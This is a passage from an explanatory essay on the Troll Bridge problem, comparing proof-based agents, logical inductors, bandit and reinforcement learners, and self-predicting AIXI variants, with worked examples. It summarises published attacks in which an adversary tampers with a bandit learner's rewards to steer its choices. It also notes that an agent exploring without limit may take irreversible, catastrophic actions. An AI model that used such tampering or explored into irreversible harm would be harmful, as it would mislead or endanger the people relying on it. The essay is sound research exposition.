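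This reasoning still has gaps. It requires that news of explosions not reach the market sooner or more often than news of safe crossings, since a run of bad news could bankrupt the enforcer before the good news arrived. It also requires that a player who keeps making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up. The author was "extremely confident" that this is true and compared it with the known results on gambler's ruin, but did not prove it.

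The author later explained that the Löbian proof fails in this market. The proof relies on the statement "if a proof of X were found, the agent would believe X", where X is the claim that crossing leads to an explosion. With capped bets, this statement can be false, because the enforcer can keep the price from moving to match the proof. The argument for X then fails, so no proof of X is found and the enforcer never has to counter one.

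With the cap, some traders can make unlimited profits by placing rapidly growing bets on statements that PA has already proved, because prices take too long to catch up with the proofs. Strictly speaking, the market is therefore no longer a logical inductor. According to the post, every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds, because the traders in its proofs never need such large bets. The post nevertheless calls the construction "horribly hacky" and predicts that a real solution will eliminate exploration steps.

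In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that an agent that reasons logically but "with some looseness" can escape the Troll Bridge proof. He is troubled that nothing in the theory of belief recommends this looseness. An agent whose beliefs follow its proofs more closely is harder to exploit, so it reasons better by ordinary standards, but it does much worse at the bridge.

According to a comment under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a logical inductor handles the five-and-ten problem correctly if it obeys the rules of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever PA has already proved, since the payoffs of the two bills are easy to prove. But giving probability 1 to a statement as soon as it is proved also makes the inductor most likely to fail at the bridge.

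## Ordinary reinforcement learners

A logical inductor stops crossing because it finds a proof and accepts it, but most learning programs never look for proofs. A reinforcement learner works by trial and error: it takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that have led to high rewards. In its simplest form it has no representation of its own code or of arithmetic, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. It doesn't need a chicken rule either, because it never proves what it will do. But it does have to explore, and a troll can punish it for exploring.

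### A learner that keeps two numbers

The simplest learner of this kind keeps one estimate for each action. In 90% of rounds it takes the action with the higher estimate. In the other 10% it explores, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to cross. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The factor 0.1 is the step size. If Q is the estimate for crossing, a safe crossing changes it to 0.9Q + 1 and an explosion changes it to 0.9Q − 1. Staying always gives a reward of 0, so its estimate remains 0 if it starts there. Outside the exploring rounds, the learner therefore crosses whenever Q is above 0.

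The initial value of Q loses its influence fairly quickly. *Multi-armed bandit*, a set of teaching notes on choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs, writes the update rule as a weighted average of the initial value and all later rewards, with recent rewards counting most. With a step size of 0.1, the initial value has a weight of 0.9ⁿ after n crossings, which is below a tenth after 22 crossings.

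Without a troll, exploration soon corrects a learner whose initial estimate is too low. Suppose Q starts at −1. The learner stays when it chooses for itself, but the coin makes it cross about once in 20 rounds. The first such crossing earns a reward of +10 and raises Q to +0.1, which is above 0, so the learner crosses by choice from then on.

The obvious way to translate Troll Bridge for this learner, which Demski considers in *Troll Bridge*, is to let the troll blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in an exploring round, and only then. What happens next depends on the initial estimate:

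| Initial Q | Choice when free | Q if the first crossing ends in an explosion | Q if the first crossing is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | stay | −1.9 | cannot happen |
| +1 | cross | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| +5 | cross | +3.5 | +5.5 |

If Q starts at −1, the learner crosses only when the coin flip makes it cross, and the troll punishes every one of those crossings. Q falls to −1.9, then −2.71, then −3.44, and approaches −10. These crossings would otherwise have corrected the learner's low estimate, but here they lower it further, so it never learns to cross.

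If Q starts at +5, the learner crosses whenever it isn't exploring and in half of the rounds when it is, so 18 of every 19 crossings are safe. An explosion on the first crossing lowers Q to +3.5, and the learner keeps crossing. It would take four explosions in a row to bring Q from +5 to below 0, and the chance that the first four crossings all end in explosions is about one in 130,000. Usually Q climbs to about +8.9, the learner's average reward per crossing, and then fluctuates around that value by about 1.

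If Q starts at +1, the outcome depends on the first crossing. There is a one in 19 chance that this crossing is exploratory, in which case the explosion lowers Q to −0.1. Staying then looks better, so every later crossing is exploratory, and the learner is in the same position as one that started at −1. If the first crossing is safe, Q rises to +1.9, and a single explosion can no longer push it below 0, because that happens only when Q is less than 10/9, or about 1.11.

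A learner that crosses will eventually switch to refusing, which is permanent. Seven explosions in a row take Q below 0 even from +10, and such a run is bound to occur over an unlimited number of rounds, though the learner will probably have crossed for many millions of rounds by then. This happens because the step size is constant, so a recent run of explosions can outweigh any amount of earlier experience.

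The teaching notes also describe a learner that gives every reward the same weight. Its first reward replaces the initial estimate, so even an enormous initial estimate cannot offset an explosion on the first crossing. If this learner starts out willing to cross, and crosses on ties, it has a 1 in 18 chance of ending up refusing, which is the chance that explosions ever outnumber safe crossings. Otherwise it crosses in its free rounds for ever.

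Exploring does neither kind of learner any good at this bridge, where the only crossings that end badly are the exploratory ones.

### Two tests for a real analogue

The learner that starts at −1 refuses to cross a bridge that would have held if it had crossed by choice. Demski does not count this as a case of Troll Bridge, despite the resemblance. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he asks of any proposed analogue whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs and, if so, whether there is still a sense that it could simply have crossed.

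The question about starting beliefs matters because some refusals are reasonable. If the agent that weighs probabilities stayed away only when it thought PA quite likely to be inconsistent, its refusal would be reasonable too. The refusal is alarming because the agent stays away whatever its prior. It also could have crossed safely, since the bridge would have held if it had crossed on a favourable estimate. The same is true of the agent that reasons and also explores.

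Whether the troll that punishes exploration stops a learner from crossing depends on the learner's starting beliefs. A learner that starts by valuing crossing at +5 will almost always keep crossing, and its good opinion of the bridge grows with experience. Demski grants that the other learners' failure is unfortunate and shows a weakness of exploration wherever the environment can detect it, but he considers this less serious than the original problem.

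He then tries to strengthen the example by suggesting that perhaps it is also dumb to cross because of a high initial estimate that no experience supports. The new troll blows up the bridge unless the learner is crossing by choice and has a record of safe crossings to justify it. A learner that starts at +5 now meets an explosion on each of its first four crossings. Q falls from +5 to +3.5, +2.15, +0.94 and −0.16, and the learner no longer chooses to cross. A learner that starts at +100 needs 23 explosions to reach the same point. Every learner of this kind ends up refusing, so the outcome does not depend on its starting estimate.

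In the reinforcement learning version of Troll Bridge, a learner can cross safely only if it already has a record of safe crossings, so it can never build one. Demski compares the learner to a person who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time. He sees nothing wrong with that reaction, and thinks the example amounts to "just messing with these agents".

Having the troll excuse the first crossing, for whatever reason, does not fix the example, because the learner's starting estimate still decides the outcome. A learner that starts at −1 gets +10 from its first exploratory crossing, which raises Q to +0.1. It will probably choose its next crossing on the basis of that experience and keep crossing. A learner that starts at −5 rises only to −3.5, so all its later crossings are exploratory and the troll punishes them.

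### Rewards that depend on the reason

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, does not allow for the troll's trigger. *Exploration from machines to humans* (2020), a review article, describes this setting as a set of states and actions, where taking an action in a state leads to a reward and a next state with fixed probabilities. The rewards may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the state and the action. At the bridge, the state is the same in every round and the action is the same in every crossing, yet the reward can be +10 or −10 depending on a coin toss inside the learner.

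The average reward for crossing therefore depends on the learner's own habit. It is about +8.9 for a learner that habitually crosses and −10 for one that habitually stays, so the rewards reinforce whichever habit the learner has. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has one correct value, and a learner can find it by exploring from any starting point. Exploration cannot correct the learner in this way here, because crossing has two possible average rewards, and exploring confirms an estimate that is near either one.

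A trigger of this type can also leave an action with no stable value. Demski mentions an example, which he credits to Eisenstat, involving Omega, a powerful predictor often used in decision theory problems. The agent suspects that Omega gives a reward of +10 for an action taken as exploration, but not for the same action taken for its own sake. Demski says learning is clearly impossible in this case.

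In a harsher version of the problem, exploratory crossings would earn a reward of +10 and deliberate ones −10. If Q for crossing starts at −1, an exploratory crossing raises it to +0.1. The learner then crosses by choice, and Q drops to −0.91. The learner now stays put until the coin sends it across again, which raises Q to +0.18, and the next deliberate crossing lowers it again. Q hovers around 0, so the learner doesn't settle on either crossing or staying.

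#### A learner that can see when it is exploring

Making the coin part of the state would restore the standard setting. Suppose the learner observes whether the current round is free or exploratory and keeps a separate estimate for crossing in each. The reward then depends only on state and action, because crossing yields +10 in a free round and −10 in an exploratory one.

This helps the learner that started at +1, because an early explosion now lowers only its estimate for exploratory rounds. It keeps crossing in free rounds, and its estimate for them rises towards +10 instead of settling near +8.9. Rare runs of bad luck can also no longer stop a hopeful learner from crossing in free rounds.

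The learner that started at −1 is no better off. In a free round it takes the action with the higher estimate, which is staying, so it never gets evidence about crossing in a free round, and its estimate for doing so remains at exactly −1. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent which can predict its exploration may learn nothing from it about other rounds. That warning applies here, although the learner is right to treat the rounds separately because they do differ. It could toss a second coin in its free rounds, but then it would be exploring in some of those too, and a troll that knew about the second coin would punish the resulting crossings.

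#### Attackers that tamper with rewards

Machine learning researchers have studied an attacker loosely similar to the troll, one that alters a bandit learner's rewards to control its choices. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) gives attacks on two popular methods, epsilon-exploration and UCB (upper confidence bound). Neither attack requires knowing the arms' true average rewards. A UCB learner adds an allowance to its estimate of each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has seldom tried, and picks the arm with the highest total.

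In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the resulting reward, then changes the reward before the learner observes it. Over T rounds, the attacker can make the learner choose an inferior arm in all but a fraction of rounds that approaches zero as T grows, while the total amount of tampering grows only as √(log T). *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) presents an attack that does not depend on which algorithm the victim runs. It targets more robust learners, designed for rewards that need not follow fixed probabilities.

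The UCB attacker uses only the arm and the reward, so it does not need the troll's power to know why the learner made its choice. A similar attacker at the bridge could report an explosion after every crossing, and the learner would eventually refuse to cross, whatever its starting estimate.

If the bridge had held each time and only the reports were false, this case would arguably pass both of Demski's tests, because the learner refuses wherever it starts and could have crossed safely. But it refuses because somebody fed it false data, not because its way of learning is flawed. In Troll Bridge, the agent has a correct description of the situation and still goes wrong. So the two tests rule out some bad analogues, but passing them doesn't guarantee a good one.

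### A troll for almost every method of exploration

The learner so far explores by tossing a coin. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a troll could also target almost all cleverer methods of exploration. It goes through Wikipedia's list of bandit algorithms, looking for a part that a troll could target, and concludes that Troll Bridge is unfair to all agents that explore, including those that reason, and so is a poor argument against any of them.

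Methods that randomise are the easy case, since the troll strikes whenever the learner does so. This covers epsilon-exploration and its many variants.

Optimistic methods explore without flipping a coin. *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, the post's example, describes a method that deliberately overestimates actions the learner has not taken. As an illustration, suppose a learner adds 6/(n + 2) to its estimate for crossing, where n is the number of times it has crossed, and crosses if the total is above 0. Suppose also that the troll strikes only when the learner crosses but would not have done so without the added amount.

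If the estimate starts at −1, the first total is −1 + 3 = +2, so the learner crosses, the bridge explodes, and the estimate falls to −1.9. The next total is −1.9 + 2 = +0.1, so the learner crosses again, and the estimate falls to −2.71. The total is then −2.71 + 1.5 = −1.21, and the learner stays from then on. If the estimate starts at +5, the learner would cross even without the added amount, so the troll does not blow up the bridge and every crossing gives a reward of +10.

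The same paper's method also takes historically rare actions, and the number of times it does so grows roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the number of such crossings equaled the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, there would be about 14 in a million rounds. The troll can punish every one. The learner then loses very little on average, but it never finds out that the bridge would have held on other occasions.

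Other methods score an action by its expected reward plus an estimate of how much the information gained from it will add to later rewards. The post's troll for these methods blows up the bridge when this estimated value of information exceeds some threshold. Suppose a learner has 100 rounds left and gives a 10% chance to "the bridge always holds" and 90% to "the bridge always explodes". Crossing once has an immediate expected value of −8. But if the bridge holds, the learner can cross in the other 99 rounds and collect 990. A 10% chance of that is worth 99, so the learner is right to try the bridge. If the troll's threshold is 50, the bridge explodes, and the learner concludes that it always will.

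A learner that starts out 99% sure the bridge is safe has much less to gain from finding out the truth. The information has a 1% chance of saving it from a loss of 990, so it is worth 9.9. That is below the threshold, and the learner crosses unharmed.

The post's complaint about punishing randomised trials therefore applies to much more than coin-tossing. All these methods assume that an action has the same results whether it is taken to learn or for any other reason, and the troll violates this assumption.

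This is a convincing defence of reinforcement learners, but it is less successful as an argument about Troll Bridge as a whole, because the fitted trolls do not do what the original troll does. In all three worked cases, a learner that starts with a high enough estimate of crossing gets across. In the post's optimistic case, the learner starts with "a significant underestimate" of crossing, and the post says only that the learner that estimates the value of information *can* end up refusing. None of the post's many examples passes Demski's test of starting beliefs.

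#### Traps

The post argues against built-in exploration for a reason unrelated to the Troll Bridge problem: some actions are irreversible, and an agent that explores forever will eventually take them. Its examples include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground.

*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about a paper written with Marcus Hutter, reports a related formal result. In any environment that is at least minimally difficult and dangerous, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong long-run performance also explores enough to kill itself. The learner in the worked example avoids this only because the example stipulates that it loses 10 and returns for the next round. A traveller who died on a real bridge would have no further rounds to learn from.

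*Musings on Exploration* favors having an agent explore only when it believes that the action is not a trap and that the knowledge will be worth what the agent gives up by exploring. Demski also prefers this to forced exploration, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. That danger is a good reason to abandon random exploration, but the troll remains a problem because it can target exploration for the value of information instead.

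### The exchange over Thompson sampling

*Musings on Exploration* allows Thompson sampling as the one exception to its claim about targets. This method, from 1933, takes each action with the probability that the learner assigns to that action being the best (Hartford 2019, *Thompson Sampling*). Thompson wanted to find out which of two medical treatments worked better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. His method attracted little interest for about 80 years, until several researchers noticed how well it performed.

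The learner draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and does whatever would be best in that world. Suppose it considers two kinds of bridge, a good one that holds in 90% of crossings and a bad one that explodes in 90%. If it gives the good bridge a probability of 80%, it crosses in 80% of rounds. It makes each of those crossings because crossing is best in the world it drew, so there is no separate exploration step for the troll to watch.

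A reader objected that the troll can exploit Thompson sampling too, because the learner still randomises when it draws its working belief. The post's author replied that Troll Bridge depends on crossing having two distinct causes, a belief that crossing is best and an exploration step, and that Thompson sampling does not separate the two. But the author then conceded that one could build a suitable troll, which would blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses even though crossing is not its highest-ranked action.

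As before, whether this troll strikes depends on the learner's starting probability for the good bridge, and the dividing line is 50%. At 80%, crossing has an expected value of +4.8, so it ranks above staying and the troll never strikes. One safe crossing raises the probability to 97%. At 30%, crossing has an expected value of −3.2. The learner still crosses in 30% of rounds at first, because it sometimes draws the good bridge, and each crossing ends in an explosion. The first explosion lowers the probability to 4.5% and the second to 0.5%, so the learner crosses more and more rarely.

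*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) rewrites Thompson sampling as a form of greedy choice, adjusted by a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If the adjustment can be separated from the rest of the choice in a single round, a troll could target it, much as it targets the bonus that an optimistic learner adds. This is an inference from the paper, which is about the performance of bandit algorithms.

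In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that learners use such indirect methods because calculating the value of information exactly often takes too much computation. With a finite list of possible worlds, each a finite Markov decision process, a sampling learner can run in polynomial time. The reader believed, without being entirely certain, that no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time.

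### Why Demski keeps the logical version apart

Whether these trolls are fair depends partly on what counts as a dumb reason for crossing. One reader of *Troll Bridge* could not find any definition under which evidential agents must fail but other agents need not. Demski answered that the troll's definition of "dumb" has to fit the decision theory being tested, and that supporters of that theory should agree that the reason looks bad. He does not start from a general definition and then see which agents fail.

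By that standard, the troll has little justification for punishing exploration. An agent that decides by proof has to admit that a proof in an inconsistent logic is a bad reason to act. But exploring is how a reinforcement learner finds out which actions are good, so its designer doesn't have to accept that exploring is a bad reason to cross.

When pressed for a general definition, Demski suggested that a reason is dumb if the agent, by its own way of evaluating consequences, expects its action to turn out badly. He thought this ambiguous in some cases, such as the chicken rule. The definition is clear enough for the worked learner, and it gives the same trigger as the troll for Thompson sampling. The bridge explodes whenever the learner crosses with an estimate below 0. This rule is more lenient than the original translation. A learner that starts at +1 or +5 never sets off an explosion,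 even in its exploring rounds, and its estimate rises towards +10. The learner that starts at −1 still never gets across.

Demski and *Musings on Exploration* both hold that the troll treats reinforcement learners unfairly, and neither finds fault with how the learners react. They disagree about agents that reason. The post puts these agents in the same class as reinforcement learners, on the view that the proof-based agent's chicken rule is an implicit exploration step. That step can occur only if PA is inconsistent, which is also what triggers the original troll. Demski accepts the resemblance between the chicken rule and exploration, and even uses it to design his troll for exploring agents. But he concludes that Troll Bridge is a problem more or less exclusively for agents that reason logically.

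His stronger argument is about where the agent's pessimism comes from. A reinforcement learner that refuses to cross either started with a low estimate for crossing or has experienced explosions, and its belief that crossing yields a reward of −10 is correct for every crossing it goes on to make. A different starting estimate would have led it to a different and equally accurate belief. The agent that weighs probabilities becomes certain, before it ever steps on the bridge, that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It reaches this certainty through a proof that no starting belief can prevent.

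Demski claims only that nobody has an obvious way to build an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that does not respect logic. In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he says that he does not want to call such an agent defective for this, and that he knows of no decision problem on which it would do badly as a result.

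## Learners whose environment reads their policy, and learners that reason

Troll Bridge has two features that the usual theory of reinforcement learning lacks. The troll responds to how the agent chooses as well as to what it does, and the agent's conclusions about itself affect its choice. A closer analogue for learners would need at least one of these features.

### Environments that respond to a policy

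*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose environment can respond to their policy, which is the probability they give to each action in each state. It models this with a *Newcomblike decision process*, which is like a Markov decision process except that the rewards and the next state can also depend on the agent's policy.

Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If one car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days, so they treat it the same every day and caution looks like a good idea. But if a whole fleet is known for caution, drivers cut in front of its cars and make their journeys longer, an effect that doesn't show up in the random trial.

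A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average from taking one box and 10p + 5 from taking both. Taking both earns 5 more whatever p is, so always taking both is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10.

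Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner is "greedy in the limit", meaning that the probability that it takes an action whose estimated value is close to the highest approaches 1. They also assume that its estimates approach the true values for the policy it converges to. Standard methods meet the second assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, uses suitable step sizes, and faces a *continuous* process, in which a small change in the policy changes what happens only slightly. Such a learner can therefore only settle on taking both boxes, whereas Slepnev's proof-based agent takes one.

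If the learner does not explore forever, a weaker condition requires only that all the actions it still takes be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box.

A learner's policy may also never converge. Every continuous process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes to the city where he expects to find them. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-exploring learner always favours one city, so its policy never converges. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10 and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, five simulated learners kept changing which move they favoured, at longer and longer intervals.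 The researchers believe that even the share of rounds in which the learner plays each move never converges in this game, but they could not prove it.

### A troll that reads the policy

Suppose the troll can read the learner's policy and blows up the bridge under any learner whose probability p of crossing is below 1. The reward for crossing is then +10 if p = 1 and −10 otherwise, and the reward for staying is 0.

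The learner that keeps two estimates and explores in 10% of rounds crosses with probability 0.95 if it favours crossing and 0.05 if it doesn't. Every crossing ends in an explosion, so it ends up refusing to cross regardless of its starting estimate, as it did when the troll demanded a record of safe crossings. A program whose only line is "cross" gets +10 every time.

Other ways of exploring do no better. Under the rule that Bell and colleagues use, a learner never takes its favourite action when it explores, so 10% exploration limits p to 0.90. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher estimates. If its estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its temperature (which controls how random it is) is 1, it crosses with probability 0.99995, and the troll still blows up the bridge.

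This process is not continuous. A policy with p = 0.999 loses 9.99 a round on average, and one with p = 1 gains 10. The process is therefore not covered by the guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists and that standard learners' estimates become accurate. A discontinuous process may have no ratifiable policy, but this one has two. Always crossing is ratifiable because crossing yields 10 when p = 1, and always staying is ratifiable because crossing would yield −10 when p = 0.

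The convergence theorem does not require continuity, but it does require the learner to become greedy in the limit, so it does not apply to a learner that explores in 10% of rounds forever. A learner that explores with probability 1/n in round n meets this requirement. It still explores infinitely often, so p is always below 1 and every crossing ends in an explosion. Its estimate for crossing approaches −10, and it settles on staying. Since −10 is the correct value of crossing for an agent that always stays, both of the theorem's assumptions hold. The learner converges to a ratifiable policy, as the theorem requires, but it is the worse of the two ratifiable policies, which the theorem does not rule out.

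A learner that stops exploring can get across. Suppose its step size is 0.1 and it stops exploring after 20 rounds. If its estimate started at +100, even 20 explosions leave it at about +3.4, so from round 21 it crosses with probability 1 and gets +10 every time. If its estimate started at +5, the explosions will almost certainly push it below 0, and it never crosses again. So the starting estimate matters again, and for this learner the problem fails the first of Demski's two tests. The learner that never stops exploring refuses to cross whatever its starting estimate, but it could have crossed safely only by giving up exploration altogether.

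The learner's total failure, whatever its starting estimate, depended on the troll's ability to tell a probability of 0.99995 from 1. A slightly less perceptive troll does much less harm. Bell and colleagues think many real environments are continuous, because even an environment with access to an agent's code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code repeatedly. Suppose the troll simulates the learner's choice ten times and blows up the bridge if any run ends in staying. If the learner crosses with probability p, the bridge holds with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.95, that is about 60%, and crossing is worth about +2 on average. If exploration fades, the value of crossing rises towards +10 for a learner that still favours it, but a learner that starts out favouring staying almost never finds the bridge intact.

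The policy-reading troll also lets through the agents that the original troll stops, because it punishes randomness regardless of whether there is a proof that crossing is bad. The proof-based agent is a deterministic program, so PA proves that if it crosses, it crosses with probability 1, and therefore that U = 10. The agent finds this proof and crosses. The agent that weighs probabilities crosses too, because its probabilities are consistent with the same theorem. Neither decision depends on knowing whether PA is consistent. The one-line program also crosses safely, although it has no reason for crossing.

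*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) also lets the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. The paper argues that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and proposes measuring this ability by running agents through a set of them. Reflection would help at the policy-reading troll's bridge, because a learner with a model of both the troll and itself could work out that its own exploration was causing the explosions.

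### Learners that predict themselves

Some recent theoretical work gives a learner a model of its own behaviour. This work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers all the environments in a very broad class and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces the planning with self-prediction. For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as its self-model predicts.

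Self-AIXI can make the same mistake as Demski's chess player, who rejects a winning queen move only because they expect to play badly after it. Suppose the queen move wins with the right follow-up and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins half the time. If Self-AIXI predicts a 20% chance that it will find the follow-up, it values the queen move at 0.2 and the quiet move at 0.5. It plays the quiet move, so it never learns that it would have found the follow-up. AIXI plans the follow-up and values the queen move at 1.

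Random exploration can correct this error. If the agent plays the queen move by chance, it then only has to compare follow-ups, and it picks the winning one. Its model of itself improves, and after enough such games it plays the queen move by choice. A troll that punished exploration could interfere with this learning, but the agent has no proof that would make it disregard what it has seen.

Mathematical guarantees for such agents have been hard to establish. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2023 results assumed, but did not construct, a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI itself. They construct one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets programs predict their own behaviour even when that behaviour depends on the device's answers. The 2023 results also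 required Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, say they can prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without such special assumptions. They also introduce an agent, AIQI, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given how it behaves. It takes the action with the highest predicted total, except in a fixed share of rounds, when it picks at random among all its actions. They prove that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, if its settings suit that margin and its initial beliefs give some weight to the true pattern of its own rewards.

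With two actions and 10% exploration, AIQI's probability of crossing never exceeds 0.95, so the policy-reading troll would blow up the bridge at every crossing. The theorem still holds, because it compares policies in an environment that responds only to actions and their history. Where every crossing ends in an explosion, staying is the best policy. AIQI also cannot simply drop its randomness. Kim and Lee cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy achieves this kind of optimality once the margin is below a quarter of the reward scale.

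#### When an action is evidence about the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it learns nothing about the bridge from its own decision to cross. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis its agent considers is a "universe" that describes both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. Each action the agent takes is then evidence about which universe it is in, so, like an EDT agent, it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

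At a bridge, the same reasoning can lead to a refusal. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to a universe where the bridge is sound and 1% to one where the bridge explodes. Suppose also that the agent crosses with probability x in the first universe and with certainty in the second. On learning that it crosses, the agent should give the exploding bridge a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99x).

- If x = 0.5, the probability is about 2%. Crossing is worth about +9.6, and the agent crosses.
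- If x = 0.001, the probability is about 91%. Crossing is worth about −8.2, and the agent stays.

In the second case, the agent is 99% sure that the bridge is sound but refuses to cross, because it expects itself to refuse whenever the bridge is sound. This refusal is the closest that any of these learners comes to the refusal of the agent that weighs probabilities. Self-AIXI, with the same 1% doubt, would value crossing at +9.8 and cross.

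But the refusal depends on x, which is part of the agent's starting beliefs, and it doesn't last. Once the agent has declined to cross one bridge, it can rule out the universe where it certainly crosses, so it crosses a second bridge of the same kind. At the original bridge, by contrast, the agent becomes certain by Löb's theorem whatever its prior, and the argument works again in every round.

Meulemans and colleagues do not need a chicken rule, because they require the agent to give every possible history a positive probability. The agent meets this requirement if one of the universes it considers is completely random. They describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Demski criticized the proof-based agent for something very similar, acting as if its choice decided whether arithmetic is consistent. Meulemans and colleagues see this behavior in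 their agents as a strength, because it also makes cooperation between similar agents possible.

### Reasoning inside a trained system

All these self-predicting agents use probabilities, and their definitions don't require them to search for proofs about themselves. A trained system might do so anyway. In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says that a highly capable, general-purpose agent produced by reinforcement learning should be interpretable as reasoning logically inside, even if nothing in the training algorithm shows it. One can then ask how that agent avoids the Troll Bridge problem, even though the problem doesn't arise in an interesting form for the training algorithm itself.

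He finds it plausible that such algorithms handle the problem well because they eventually discard any internal model that fails it. This could work if training included bridges guarded by the original troll, which acts only if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Refusals would earn 0 and crossings +10, so training would strengthen whatever internal process led to crossing. The trained system would only have to stop letting a Löbian proof determine its action, even if it never found a mistake in the proof. The derivation would then fail, because a proof that crossing is bad would no longer imply that the agent won't choose to cross.

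Training cannot select for crossing if the system never crosses during training or first meets a bridge after training. A system that learns to cross bridges might still refuse to act in an unfamiliar problem with the same structure. Demski treats understanding the correct reasoning as separate from getting the right behaviour. He thinks this understanding matters to anyone interested in counterfactuals, but he does not claim that AI alignment is likely to depend on it.

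A language model asked whether the traveller should cross can answer as an observer, and an observer who trusts PA can recommend crossing without difficulty. Its answer would therefore not settle how a trained system behaves. A real test would have to make the explosion depend on a flaw in the model's own way of choosing, and then check what the model does after it has found the proof that crossing leads to disaster.

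## Designs meant to cross, and what they cost

An agent that decides by proof has a problem with or without the chicken rule. Without the rule, a spurious proof can stop it from crossing even a bridge with no troll, just as such a proof stops the agent in the five-and-ten problem from taking the $10.

The chicken rule gets the agent across the ordinary bridge, but it also gives the agent a dumb reason to cross. The Löbian argument at the troll's bridge depends on that reason, and in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls the rule the "original perpetrator". Searching for proofs from the highest payoff down serves the same purpose as the rule, but a troll designed around that search order keeps the agent from crossing too.

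A design that crosses must therefore make the argument fail at another step. The argument works only if the agent finds the proof that crossing is bad and lowers its value for crossing as a result. Löb's theorem must also hold for whatever the agent treats as a proof.

### Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Demski's preferred solution is to stop proofs from fixing the value of an action and have the agent judge actions by a separate notion of counterfactual. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for such a design. Demski resisted it for a long time because he saw no way to determine which logical counterfactuals are correct. He later realised that Eisenstat was not asking for correct ones. The axioms of probability require only that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 1, and leave open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise impose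 a few constraints and leave the rest to the agent.

Demski calls the most liberal theory of this kind "permissive". It writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case" and has one basic axiom:

**If C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.**

So when a counterfactual's condition actually happens, its prediction has to match the outcome. An agent that believes it would get +10 by crossing can test this by crossing. It needs no chicken rule, because C(A|B) still makes sense when the agent is certain that B is false. It is also not forced to explore, and experiments only when it expects to gain more from the knowledge than it loses by experimenting.

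Let X again be "if A crosses, U = −10", and assume that PA proves X. An evidential agent would value crossing at −10. The permissive theory has no axiom that turns a proof of X into the counterfactual "if A were to cross, U would be −10", so an agent using it can still value crossing at +10. If this agent crosses, it may have done so because crossing looked good, in which case the troll does nothing. The step from □X to X therefore fails, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

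The axiom has an odd effect under that assumption. If PA proves X, then "A crosses" and "A would get +10 by crossing" cannot both be true, since the axiom would give U = +10. An agent that respects logic must therefore give the two statements probabilities that add up to at most 1. If it is 90% sure of the counterfactual, it can be at most 10% sure that it will cross, even though it is about to. The design still works because the agent has no chicken rule for its mistaken prediction to trigger, and because the assumed proof does not exist.

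### The Dutch-book objection

Demski still thinks the permissive theory is wrong. He says he can build a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens.

The difference can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent would be 90% sure that the bridge holds if it learned that it had crossed, but its counterfactual probability that the bridge would hold if it crossed is only 50%. It acts on the counterfactual, so crossing and staying are both worth 0 to it, and it gives each action a probability of one half. A bookie then makes it three offers.

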